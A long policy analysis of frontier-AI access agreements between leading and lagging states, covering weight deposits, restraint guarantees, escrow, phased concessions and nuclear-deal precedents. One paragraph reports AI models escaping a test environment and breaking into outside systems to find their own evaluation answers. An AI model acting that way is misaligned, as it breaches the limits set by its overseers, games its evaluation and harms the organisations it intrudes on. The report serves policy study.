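A neutral state or an international agency could hold a copy of the weights and run it for the laggard if the leader cut the service without an agreed reason. Doing so would also penalise the leader for breaking its word. This arrangement comes closest to a fuel bank, but it carries a greater security risk because a thief could copy the weights without removing them. The copy would also become outdated unless the leader kept replacing it, which a leader planning to break the agreement would not do. Depositing an older model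 would reduce the damage from a theft and still keep essential services running.

Reserved compute in a third country would help the laggard only if it also had a model to run, such as deposited weights or an open-weight model, and if the country were beyond the leader's legal reach. A Chinese company could not count on a large block of American chips in Malaysia, for example, because the export rule of November 2026 requires Washington's permission for such a service.

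A notice period would give users time to move to another system, but it works badly in an emergency. The agreement could therefore distinguish between reasons for withdrawal. The leader might suspend an account involved in an attack at once but have to give 90 days' notice of a change in policy. Somebody other than the leader, such as a panel, would need to judge what counts as an emergency, or the leader could treat every withdrawal as one. The panel might have to decide within hours, with access to evidence that the leader considers secret.

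A less demanding protection would be a guaranteed minimum, under which the leader could suspend its newest model but would have to keep an older one running unless there was a serious breach. Anthropic's customers had something like this in June, when the company's other models stayed online. The guarantee would do little for a state that the leader had decided to cut off completely, because the older model would still run on the leader's computers.

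### Exit options

A lagging state with good alternatives needs less of this protection, and a leader can demand less from it. The conditions a lagging state will accept depend on how much better the hosted model is than the best system it could use without those conditions.

Open-weight models are the easiest alternative because no provider can switch off a downloaded copy. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 in finding the flaws in the Amazon report, comes from a Chinese series with published weights. Foreigners shut out by the June order therefore had a substitute for that one task. The August framework would not change this, since it explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios also reported that limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately.

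The substitutes are weaker for the hardest cyber work, where Anthropic claims Mythos 5 has no equal. But the company predicted in June that many other developers would have models of the earlier Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. If so, a leader that demanded a ten-year limit on development in return for such a model would be offering an advantage that might not last a year.

A state that switched from American hosting to Chinese models would still be at risk from decisions made in China. A Chinese developer can withhold its next model, as the leading laboratories already seem to do with their best ones. The Chinese government can also restrict exports. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms that use personal data, to a list of exports that need a licence, though the list covers transfers of technology and is not a general ban on publishing weights.

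A group of middle powers could also build its own model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the memo by Abecassis and colleagues, recommend this for countries such as Sweden. In their view, the strongest cyber capability available to Europe comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. Members of a partnership would have guaranteed access to their own models. They could pool computers in several countries through distributed training, in which separate data centres share a training run. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States. The newest distributed methods have not been shown to work at the scale of the largest frontier models.

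Such a project could improve its members' bargaining position before it produced a competitive model, if Washington believed they would finish it. After the June suspension, an executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments planned to work with American technology where they could, and added, "We’ll build around what we can’t." Cohere sells to governments that want alternatives, so it has reason to encourage that view. Even so, each sudden withdrawal makes it easier to argue for a separate programme in partner capitals, and a leading state that wants its partners not to build their own would have to take this into account.

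### Whether access makes a state safer

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also object that even perfectly reliable access to a frontier model gives a state no say in how its developer trains it, how closely anyone supervises it or how fast the developer moves to the next one. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. A guaranteed subscription would not have made a Swedish hospital any safer from either failure.

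This is a strong argument against treating access as a complete safety policy, but access can still reduce some dangers. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, by Anthropic's count, and once a flaw is repaired, neither a criminal nor an escaped model can exploit it. Access for testing, of the kind AISI has had, also gives a foreign government a chance to warn about a model before its release, though the developer can ignore the warning.

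A multinational developer would give its members more control over training, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not favour safety by default. It might face the same pressure to keep up with American and Chinese rivals. It would also be hard to combine with a managed-access agreement, because a state that had promised the leader not to train advanced models could not help train one.

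## Mutual guarantees

A laggard that gives up its own AI programme depends on the leader in two ways. It needs the leader to keep the service running, and it needs the leader not to turn its growing superiority against it. The leader has its own worries, since a laggard unhappy with its position might steal the technology or try to destroy it. A complete agreement would therefore contain at least five promises:

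- **Continued supply.** The leader provides the agreed access and withdraws it only for agreed reasons.
- **Restraint.** The leader never uses superior AI to threaten the laggard's survival.
- **A development limit.** The laggard does not build AI beyond an agreed level.
- **No theft of weights.** The laggard does not acquire a frontier model by hacking, spying or bribing employees.
- **No attack on data centres.** The laggard does not use missiles, malware or saboteurs to stop the leader's progress.

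Restraint and the promise not to attack form a mutual guarantee, similar to the one made at Locarno in 1925, when France and Germany promised not to attack each other. The ban on theft supports the development limit, because a laggard that stole weights would have a frontier model without training one. The laggard has to stop building now, but the leader's restraint will matter most in several years, when the laggard may no longer be able to respond to a breach.

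### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was that states misjudge each other, because each has reason to hide how strong and determined it is. Another was the commitment problem, in which both sides would do better with a deal than with war, but one of them will later have reason to break it. In 2006 Robert Powell showed how a fast enough shift in power can create a commitment problem that leads to war, even when neither side hides anything.

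Suppose a leader and a laggard are dividing a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war would cost each of them 0.1 and settle who gets the prize in both years. The laggard would win with probability 0.6 if it fought now, but only 0.1 next year, when the leader has better AI.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the laggard. The most the leader can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year, a war would be worth only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 to the laggard, so the leader could avoid a fight without giving it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, which is less than 1.1, so the laggard attacks now.

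If the leader gives up this year's prize, it can prevent the war by also guaranteeing the laggard more than 0.1 of next year's. War leaves the leader with 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so any guarantee between 0.1 and 0.3 makes both sides better off than war. If the leader guarantees 0.2, for example, it keeps 0.8. But once next year comes, the leader can gain 0.2 by breaking its promise and keeping everything. The laggard foresees this, so it will believe the promise only if the leader would lose more than 0.2 by breaking it.

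The example works only because the laggard is fairly strong today. If its chance of winning now were 0.5, fighting would be worth 0.9 and it would accept this year's prize without any guarantee. A weak laggard such as Portugal would not bomb American data centres, but it could still refuse to sign. A stronger laggard could keep building its own AI, which is a less violent way of acting before its position gets worse.

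### Preventive attacks on AI projects

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller lists possible AI targets: data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The methods range from missile strikes and cyberattacks to assassination and sabotage too subtle for the victim to notice.

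The United States has considered such an attack before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that it seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, which shows that a government can also decide to live with the shift in power.

China might not want to attack American AI. Mueller suggests it could let the Americans make the breakthroughs, copy them, and try to put them to better use. Under that strategy, China would prioritise espionage, and an attack would destroy what it hoped to learn from. China would therefore give up more by promising not to steal weights than by promising not to attack data centres.

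The size of the power shift is also uncertain. Fearon himself argues in the same collection that advanced AI will not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could never realistically test a strike to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, keep systems offline, or deliver weapons by routes missile defences do not cover. So even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. On this argument, China has less to fear from American AI than the two-year example suggests, and laggards without nuclear weapons have more. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still provoke an attack.

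He describes three ways to avert an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival and reward it for holding back. It is hard to threaten retaliation convincingly when the attack might be an untraceable cyberattack. Reassurance can include greater transparency or agreements to share technology, and a managed-access agreement would be one way to reassure the rival.

### What would make restraint believable

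*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The paper considers a policy that the United States adopts alone and leaves agreements between several states for future research. Its analysis is still relevant to managed-access agreements, because the leading state would have to make the same promise, and that would be the hardest part of its side of the agreement.

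They identify two problems. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may mean little to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that the leading state's intentions can change. A president who wants restraint will leave office, and the next may be more tempted by overwhelming power.

Their formal model gives a threshold for the second problem. A rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 10 from the war and 100 from domination, it attacks when the risk is above 10 percent.

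A leader can try to prove its intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture of goodwill | No |
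| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

Sunk costs fail to show that a leader is honest because an aggressive leader has more reason to bear them. Suppose the leader would lose 5 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 20 from dominating its rival. An honest leader would bear a sunk cost of up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would bear up to 25, since it would avoid the same war and also gain the 20. An aggressive leader will bear any cost that an honest one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader bear it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

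The other two kinds can work because they change what the leader would gain by breaking its word. With a penalty of 20 or more, even an aggressive leader does best by keeping its promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think that breaking a promise would still do some damage to the state's reputation, though probably not enough to make the promise credible.

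They suggest several modest near-term steps. American developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could gain more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Each step is weak alone, and the legal ones would need careful drafting. For instance, an unsuccessful 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which would exclude an automated attack that involved no soldiers and lasted only a few hours.

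### Making domination impossible

A leader could also try to remove its own ability to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for a devastating cyberattack, or that refuses to help with one even when its own government asks. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to fear the leader's AI.

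No state could give this guarantee today. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that the models it knew about were safe and that the leader had no secret ones. A harmless model might also help invent a new weapon that works without AI, or help train a successor that lacks the restriction. Blocking all these routes could mean giving up much useful research.

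Weapons could have similar limits, such as a missile that disables itself when it crosses into a rival's airspace. A limit based on location is easier to build than one that allows a weapon to fire only in self-defence, because a self-defence weapon has to judge who attacked first, and both sides would try to fool it. But limits on a few weapons would reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal had none.

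### Escrow

Escrow is a more concrete guarantee. The leader gives something valuable to an independent third party and forfeits it by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties.

The first problem is when to return the deposit. An aggressive leader that gets it back after ten years can wait until then to attack. The most promising solution proposed is a deposit that the leader can keep using. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train or run models. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

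The amount is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive leader might be politically impossible, and one that Congress would accept might look trivial after a few years of AI-driven growth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts.

Finally, a leader powerful enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the deposit back. A host ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack would force the leader to strike in two places at once, which is harder but perhaps still possible.

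Using chips as the deposit would bring further problems. They age quickly, so the leader would have to keep sending new ones for the deposit to hold its value. If the leader ran its best models on them, the weights would be stored in a foreign country, where the laggard might find them easier to steal. The host country would also need to be independent of both Washington and Beijing, and few such countries have enough electricity for large data centres.

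### Partial reassurance and threatened sabotage

Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain it would be dominated, but they think a real rival would be much less certain. It might doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case the guarantee would need to last only until the rival caught up.

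Suppose a rival thinks each of these three things has a 50 percent chance of happening if the ones before it happen. It then puts the risk of domination at 12.5 percent, and if its threshold for attacking is 10 percent, as in the earlier example, it attacks. Guarantees that lowered the last chance from 50 to 35 percent would cut the risk to about 9 percent, and the rival would not attack. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows where a real government's threshold lies, but they show why guarantees that are far from perfect may be enough.

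Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead of trust. They argue that militaries want the most dangerous AI abilities, that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. In their view, rivals can already protect themselves, because a state that bids for dominance must expect others to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on a rival's project and secretly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power, and then bomb the data centre itself.

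The threat of sabotage works only while data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and they want states to agree not to fortify them. In a managed-access agreement, the laggard would instead promise to leave the leader's data centres alone. China would thus give up its own means of protection in return for an American promise. A conditional promise might be easier to accept, with the laggard free to resume sabotage only if the leader broke the agreement. The two sides would then have to agree on what counts as a breach, and a laggard that acted on a false alarm could start the war that the guarantee was meant to prevent.

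The two approaches overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to show which data centres are harmless, mention off-switches that several states would control jointly, and hope for an eventual détente with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They differ from Patell and Guest mainly in expecting cooperation to grow out of deterrence. Deterrence by sabotage also offers little to a weak lagging state such as Portugal, which could not carry out the threat and has to rely on promises or on a stronger state's protection.

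### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. The Clinton administration reviewed its policy in 1993 and began to offer Ukraine partnership and more flexible aid, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Ukraine ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 16 November 1994. On 5 December the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest. The bargain also included civilian technology, as Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads.

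The memorandum's title refers to "security assurances", and its terms are weaker than a guarantee. The three powers reaffirmed their commitment to "respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" and to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against it. They also ruled out economic coercion, and they pledged not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked alongside a nuclear-armed ally. They agreed to "consult" if a question arose about these commitments.

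In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". The summary in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine entry *Budapest Memorandum* leaves out the nuclear condition, which makes the promise sound broader than it was. Russia could also veto Security Council action, and no signatory promised to defend Ukraine.

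Ukraine had asked for more, but diplomats quoted in WISE International's *NPT and East Europe*, a digest of news reports from 1994, said Western powers could hardly give it what they had refused Poland and Hungary, and that doing so would look like giving in to nuclear blackmail.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine called for the promised consultations in March 2014, but Russia did not take part. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding commitments. The treaty record in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) shows that Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014. The United States and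 Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, but they did not send troops to fight.

Some people conclude that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent would reliably keep Russia out. Others reply that Moscow controlled the launch codes, that Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to build a usable force, and that both Russia and the West would have isolated it in the meantime. If they are right, Ukraine was still better off accepting an unenforceable promise than trying to keep the weapons.

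People also disagree about which promise failed. Russia broke its commitment outright. Washington and London kept theirs on a literal reading of the text, though many Ukrainians understood it to mean more. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a real defence guarantee would have worked, because nobody gave one. It closely fits Patell and Guest's two problems, since Russia's government changed its aims over twenty years and Ukraine had lost its bargaining power by 1996, when the last warheads left. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, so Russia risked only damage to its reputation and whatever penalties other states later chose to impose.

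### Libya

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya handed over its nuclear equipment, and the United States lifted most sanctions and restored diplomatic relations over the next few years. Neither the United States nor Britain publicly promised to defend Gaddafi's government or to stay out if Libyans rose against it.

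Libyans rose against Gaddafi's government in February 2011. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians the following month, and the United States, Britain, France and others began air strikes that helped the rebels win. Rebel fighters killed Gaddafi in October. In March, North Korea's government had already called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

That reading leaves out several facts. Libya was far from having a nuclear weapon in 2003, so keeping the programme might not have given it one by 2011. The intervention followed an uprising that nobody had planned in 2003, and the disarmament deal didn't cover the government's treatment of its own people. Libya hadn't fully complied either, as the new authorities found undeclared chemical weapons after Gaddafi fell. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will probably care more about what happened to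 Gaddafi than about these distinctions.

Libya matters for the wording of a restraint promise. A leader could sincerely promise not to threaten another state's survival and still believe the promise allows helping a rebellion against that state's government. China's leaders would presumably want the promise to rule out both, including AI-driven propaganda aimed at the Communist Party's rule. Many American politicians would find it hard to promise to protect a foreign government from its own citizens.

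The Libyan case also suggests that domestic law may not restrain the leading state. According to Patell and Guest, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to end unauthorised fighting after 60 days. A rival would have reason to doubt that Congress could enforce a promise of restraint.

### Would China keep its promises?

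These two cases concern broken or missing promises to the weaker side. The opposite objection is that the weaker side would take the benefits and evade its duties. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape the obligations. In their view, American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would block its enforcement in China. Because China is behind, any rule that slowed both sides would also help it to catch up.

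Their evidence includes several recent incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, of which roughly four intrusions succeeded. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms-control treaties. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section on recent AI events, which they then edited.)

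The incidents show that Chinese organisations will try to get American technology by forbidden means. They are weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep a promise, because the rules in question were American laws or company terms that it had never accepted. The German and Soviet cases do involve broken treaties, but other governments broke them.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better test because China took a benefit and accepted a limit. An international fund paid China to stop making these chemicals, and China closed its declared production. Scientists then found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings and China tightened enforcement. This looks like neither faithful compliance nor the deliberate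 state cheating that Dodge and Hochberg predict. But outsiders could measure the gas in the air, while a secret training run leaves no such trace.

China's nuclear record is also mixed. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but it never ratified it. It has announced no tests since then, but American officials have accused it of secretly carrying out small ones.

The assumption that the United States is bound by its agreements is also open to question. A Chinese negotiator could cite the Tarapur fuel dispute with India to argue that the leader, rather than the lagging state, would take the benefits and leave.

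The objection's importance depends on what the United States has granted. If China cheated, the United States could not recall chips or weights. It could cut off access to a hosted model, though, and would lose mainly what China had already distilled and the time it had spent wrongly believing that China was complying with the limit. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore strongest against generous grants and against limits that would also slow the United States.

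They recommend that the United States deny China the technology as broadly as possible and develop its own AI as fast as it can. This would avoid the risk of China cheating on an agreement, but it would also aim to produce the rapid shift in power that, in the two-year example, gives the weaker side a reason to attack while it still can.

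## Phased concessions

Each side of a managed-access agreement fears that the other will take what it wants and then stop keeping its commitments. A phased concession reduces the temptation to do this because one side gives what it promised in steps, taking each step only after the other side has taken one of its own. The Allies tried this after the First World War, when they planned to leave the occupied Rhineland in stages as Germany carried out the peace treaty.

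### Why smaller steps are safer

Suppose the leader plans to hand over something valuable, and the laggard could gain 100 by taking all of it and then breaking its promise. If the laggard keeps its promise, it gains 4 from the agreement in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 0.9 times the same benefit today, a benefit in the period after that is worth 0.81 times as much, and so on. The later benefits are then worth a total of 4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 today.

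If the leader hands over everything at once, the laggard gains 100 by cheating and loses 36, so it cheats. If the leader divides the transfer into four steps of 25 and stops for good at the first breach, the laggard would gain only 25 by cheating at any step and still lose 36, so it complies every time. Three equal steps would also work, but only narrowly, because the laggard would gain about 33 by cheating.

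This holds only if the leader notices a breach before taking its next step and each part is worth about 25 on its own. If the leader notices one step late, the laggard collects 25 now and another 25 a period later, together worth 47.5, and cheating is worthwhile again. Splitting a model's weights into four deliveries would achieve nothing, because a quarter of the weights is useless on its own and the last delivery completes a working copy.

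The laggard also has to expect the agreement to last. If it sees a 10 percent chance in each period that the leader will leave, the effective discount factor falls to 0.81 and the future is worth only about 17. The leader would then need at least six steps instead of four.

The leader is also tempted to break its promises, and michel, like Patell and Guest, warns that this temptation may grow as AI makes the leader stronger. If continuing the agreement were worth 2 per period to the leader instead of 4, its future value would be 18, and the leader would break a promise to gain 25. Smaller steps would help for a while, but once continuing is worth nothing to the leader, it would break its promise however small the step.

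The last step is a problem even without such a change. If the benefits end when the leader hands over the last part, the laggard then has no reason to comply. The leader expects this and withholds the last part, and the exchange unravels back to its first step, like the regular payments in Stafford and Trager's model. Some benefits therefore have to continue after the last step. At 4 a period, they must run for at least 12 periods to outweigh a gain of 25.

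Trading a reversible step for an irreversible one is also dangerous. If a state destroys a reactor in return for suspended sanctions, the other government can restore the sanctions in a day, while the state would need years to build another reactor. A leader that gave away weights in return for a pause in training would run the same risk, because the lagging state could resume training and keep the weights.

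### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States offered North Korea two modern power reactors in exchange for its plutonium programme. According to KEDO, the international consortium that was to build the new reactors, the programme consisted of a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly complete reprocessing plant. The new light-water reactors would be less useful for making bombs. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreed Framework* (1994), a copy of the full text, gives this order:

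1. Within a month, North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, and the IAEA monitors the freeze.
2. Within three months, the United States starts supplying heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy. Deliveries rise to 500,000 tons a year.
3. The consortium tries to sign a reactor contract within six months. Once it has, regular inspections resume at the nuclear sites that are not frozen.
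4. When a significant part of the reactor project is complete, but before key nuclear components arrive, North Korea comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement. This includes letting the IAEA check its original declaration of nuclear material.
5. The reactors, with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, are due by 2003. North Korea finishes dismantling its old plants when the new ones are complete.

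The early steps were modest. The first year's oil was only 50,000 tons (Congressional Research Service, 2002), and North Korea could restart a frozen reactor. Requiring full inspections before the key nuclear components were delivered was a sensible safeguard, because a reactor building without those components produces neither electricity nor plutonium. But the agreement left what each side most wanted until the end, when either might have lost patience.

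The American promise also depended on Congress, which had not signed it. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the interim energy. He could not promise the money, because Congress controlled it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* that Congress had a critical role in whether his administration could carry out the deal.

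Both sides fell behind. The consortium did not sign the reactor contract until December 1995, oil shipments often came late, and the United States kept most of its sanctions for years. North Korea sent a submarine into South Korean waters in 1996 and fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* attributes the construction delays to such events, especially the missile test, and gives 2008 as the earliest likely date for the first reactor.

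In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied having admitted this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors and prepared to restart its reactor. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

One explanation is that North Korea cheated. The framework committed it to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, so on this view it took the oil while starting a second way to build a bomb. Another is that the United States failed to deliver, and North Korea pursued enrichment as a hedge. The reactors were years late, the two countries never normalized relations, and a leaked 2002 American nuclear review named North Korea as a possible target even though the framework had promised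 formal assurances against nuclear attack.

The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. The Bush administration wanted the full inspections to begin early because the IAEA expected them to take years. North Korea pointed out that the text did not require them until much of the reactor project was complete.

North Korea seems to have started buying enrichment equipment in the late 1990s, before President Bush took office, so his hostility cannot fully explain the secret programme. Slow American delivery could still be part of the reason. North Korea showed American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010, which confirmed that the programme was real, but it is unclear how far the work had advanced by 2002.

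The freeze kept a plutonium reactor shut for eight years, a considerable achievement given that North Korea received only some fuel oil and an unfinished building site in return. But the reactor's spent fuel stayed in storage in North Korea, which said after the deal collapsed that it had extracted the plutonium. Because the freeze was easy to reverse, it was easier for North Korea to accept, but it also left the country close to a bomb when the deal failed.

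### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The Iran agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set more exact limits and scheduled the exchange much earlier. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant for ten years. It also agreed to limit its stockpile for 15 years to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent, and sent much of the excess abroad in return for natural uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

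EEAS's *Annex V*, the part of the agreement published by the EU's diplomatic service that sets the order of steps, divides the exchange like this:

| Stage | Iran's steps | Steps by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 2015 | Prepares for wider inspections | The EU and the US president sign the legal acts that lift sanctions, with effect from the next stage |
| Implementation Day, January 2016 | Completes the agreed cuts, and the IAEA confirms them | Sanctions relief takes effect at the same moment |
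| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Asks its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol | The US government asks Congress to repeal its sanctions laws, and the EU lifts more of its own sanctions |
| Termination Day, October 2025 | Some limits continue | The UN closes the case, and the EU ends its remaining nuclear sanctions |

This largely solved the problem of who goes first. The West had its paperwork ready before Iran made its cuts, and one IAEA report triggered the relief. But until Transition Day the main American concession was a set of presidential waivers, which the next president could stop renewing. Iran could also reverse some of its cuts, because it had stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, but it could not quickly replace the uranium it had sent abroad.

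### How snapback worked

The agreement's best-known device is snapback. Normally, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran after a breach. *Resolution 2231 (2015)* instead required the Council to vote on *continuing* sanctions relief within 30 days of a participant reporting "significant non-performance". If that vote failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions returned automatically. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the issue had been settled. If sanctions did return, companies would not be penalized for earlier business that the agreement had allowed.

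Snapback protected only one side. If the United States broke the agreement, Iran could complain and stop complying, but nothing would automatically restore its trade. According to Wasil and colleagues' summary of the IAEA's reports, Iran complied at first. The agency did find that Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water in 2016. The United States broke the agreement in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions. His administration argued that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts.

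Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA estimate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That enrichment level is much closer to weapons grade than to the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Opponents of the 2025 snapback recalled that thirteen members of the Security Council had replied that the US notice was not valid (Iran International, *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*). Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia then voted to continue the sanctions relief (Arms Control Association, *Iran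 to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay snapback for six months also failed, with nine votes against (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025), and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran rejected the result, arguing that the three European countries had in effect abandoned the deal themselves and had skipped its dispute procedure, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The Europeans' power to restore sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025, so they had to act before then. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection duties and dealt with its enriched uranium, but said that Iran did not engage seriously with the offer.

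Snapback thus worked as a voting procedure, but it did not bring back the limits or the inspectors, who had lost access to the main enrichment sites when Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025.

### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war and start a new exchange of concessions. Under the text printed in News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026), Washington would let Iran export oil at once and lift its naval blockade within 30 days. Iran would let ships through the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear programme unchanged. Later it would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, on a schedule linked to the end of sanctions. The two governments had 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate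 that schedule.

An American official compared the memorandum to a "dial" that would increase economic relief as Iran's behaviour improved, according to International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran*. But the text did not specify how much relief each improvement would bring. Within days, the head of the IAEA said inspections were bound to follow from the memorandum, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they would come only under a final agreement and after practical steps to end all sanctions (Mint's *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear sites will be inspected*). The United States and North Korea had quarrelled over much the same issue.

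The ceasefire broke down two weeks after it was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). By 1 December the talks had been deadlocked for months and the US Navy was again blockading Iranian ports (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

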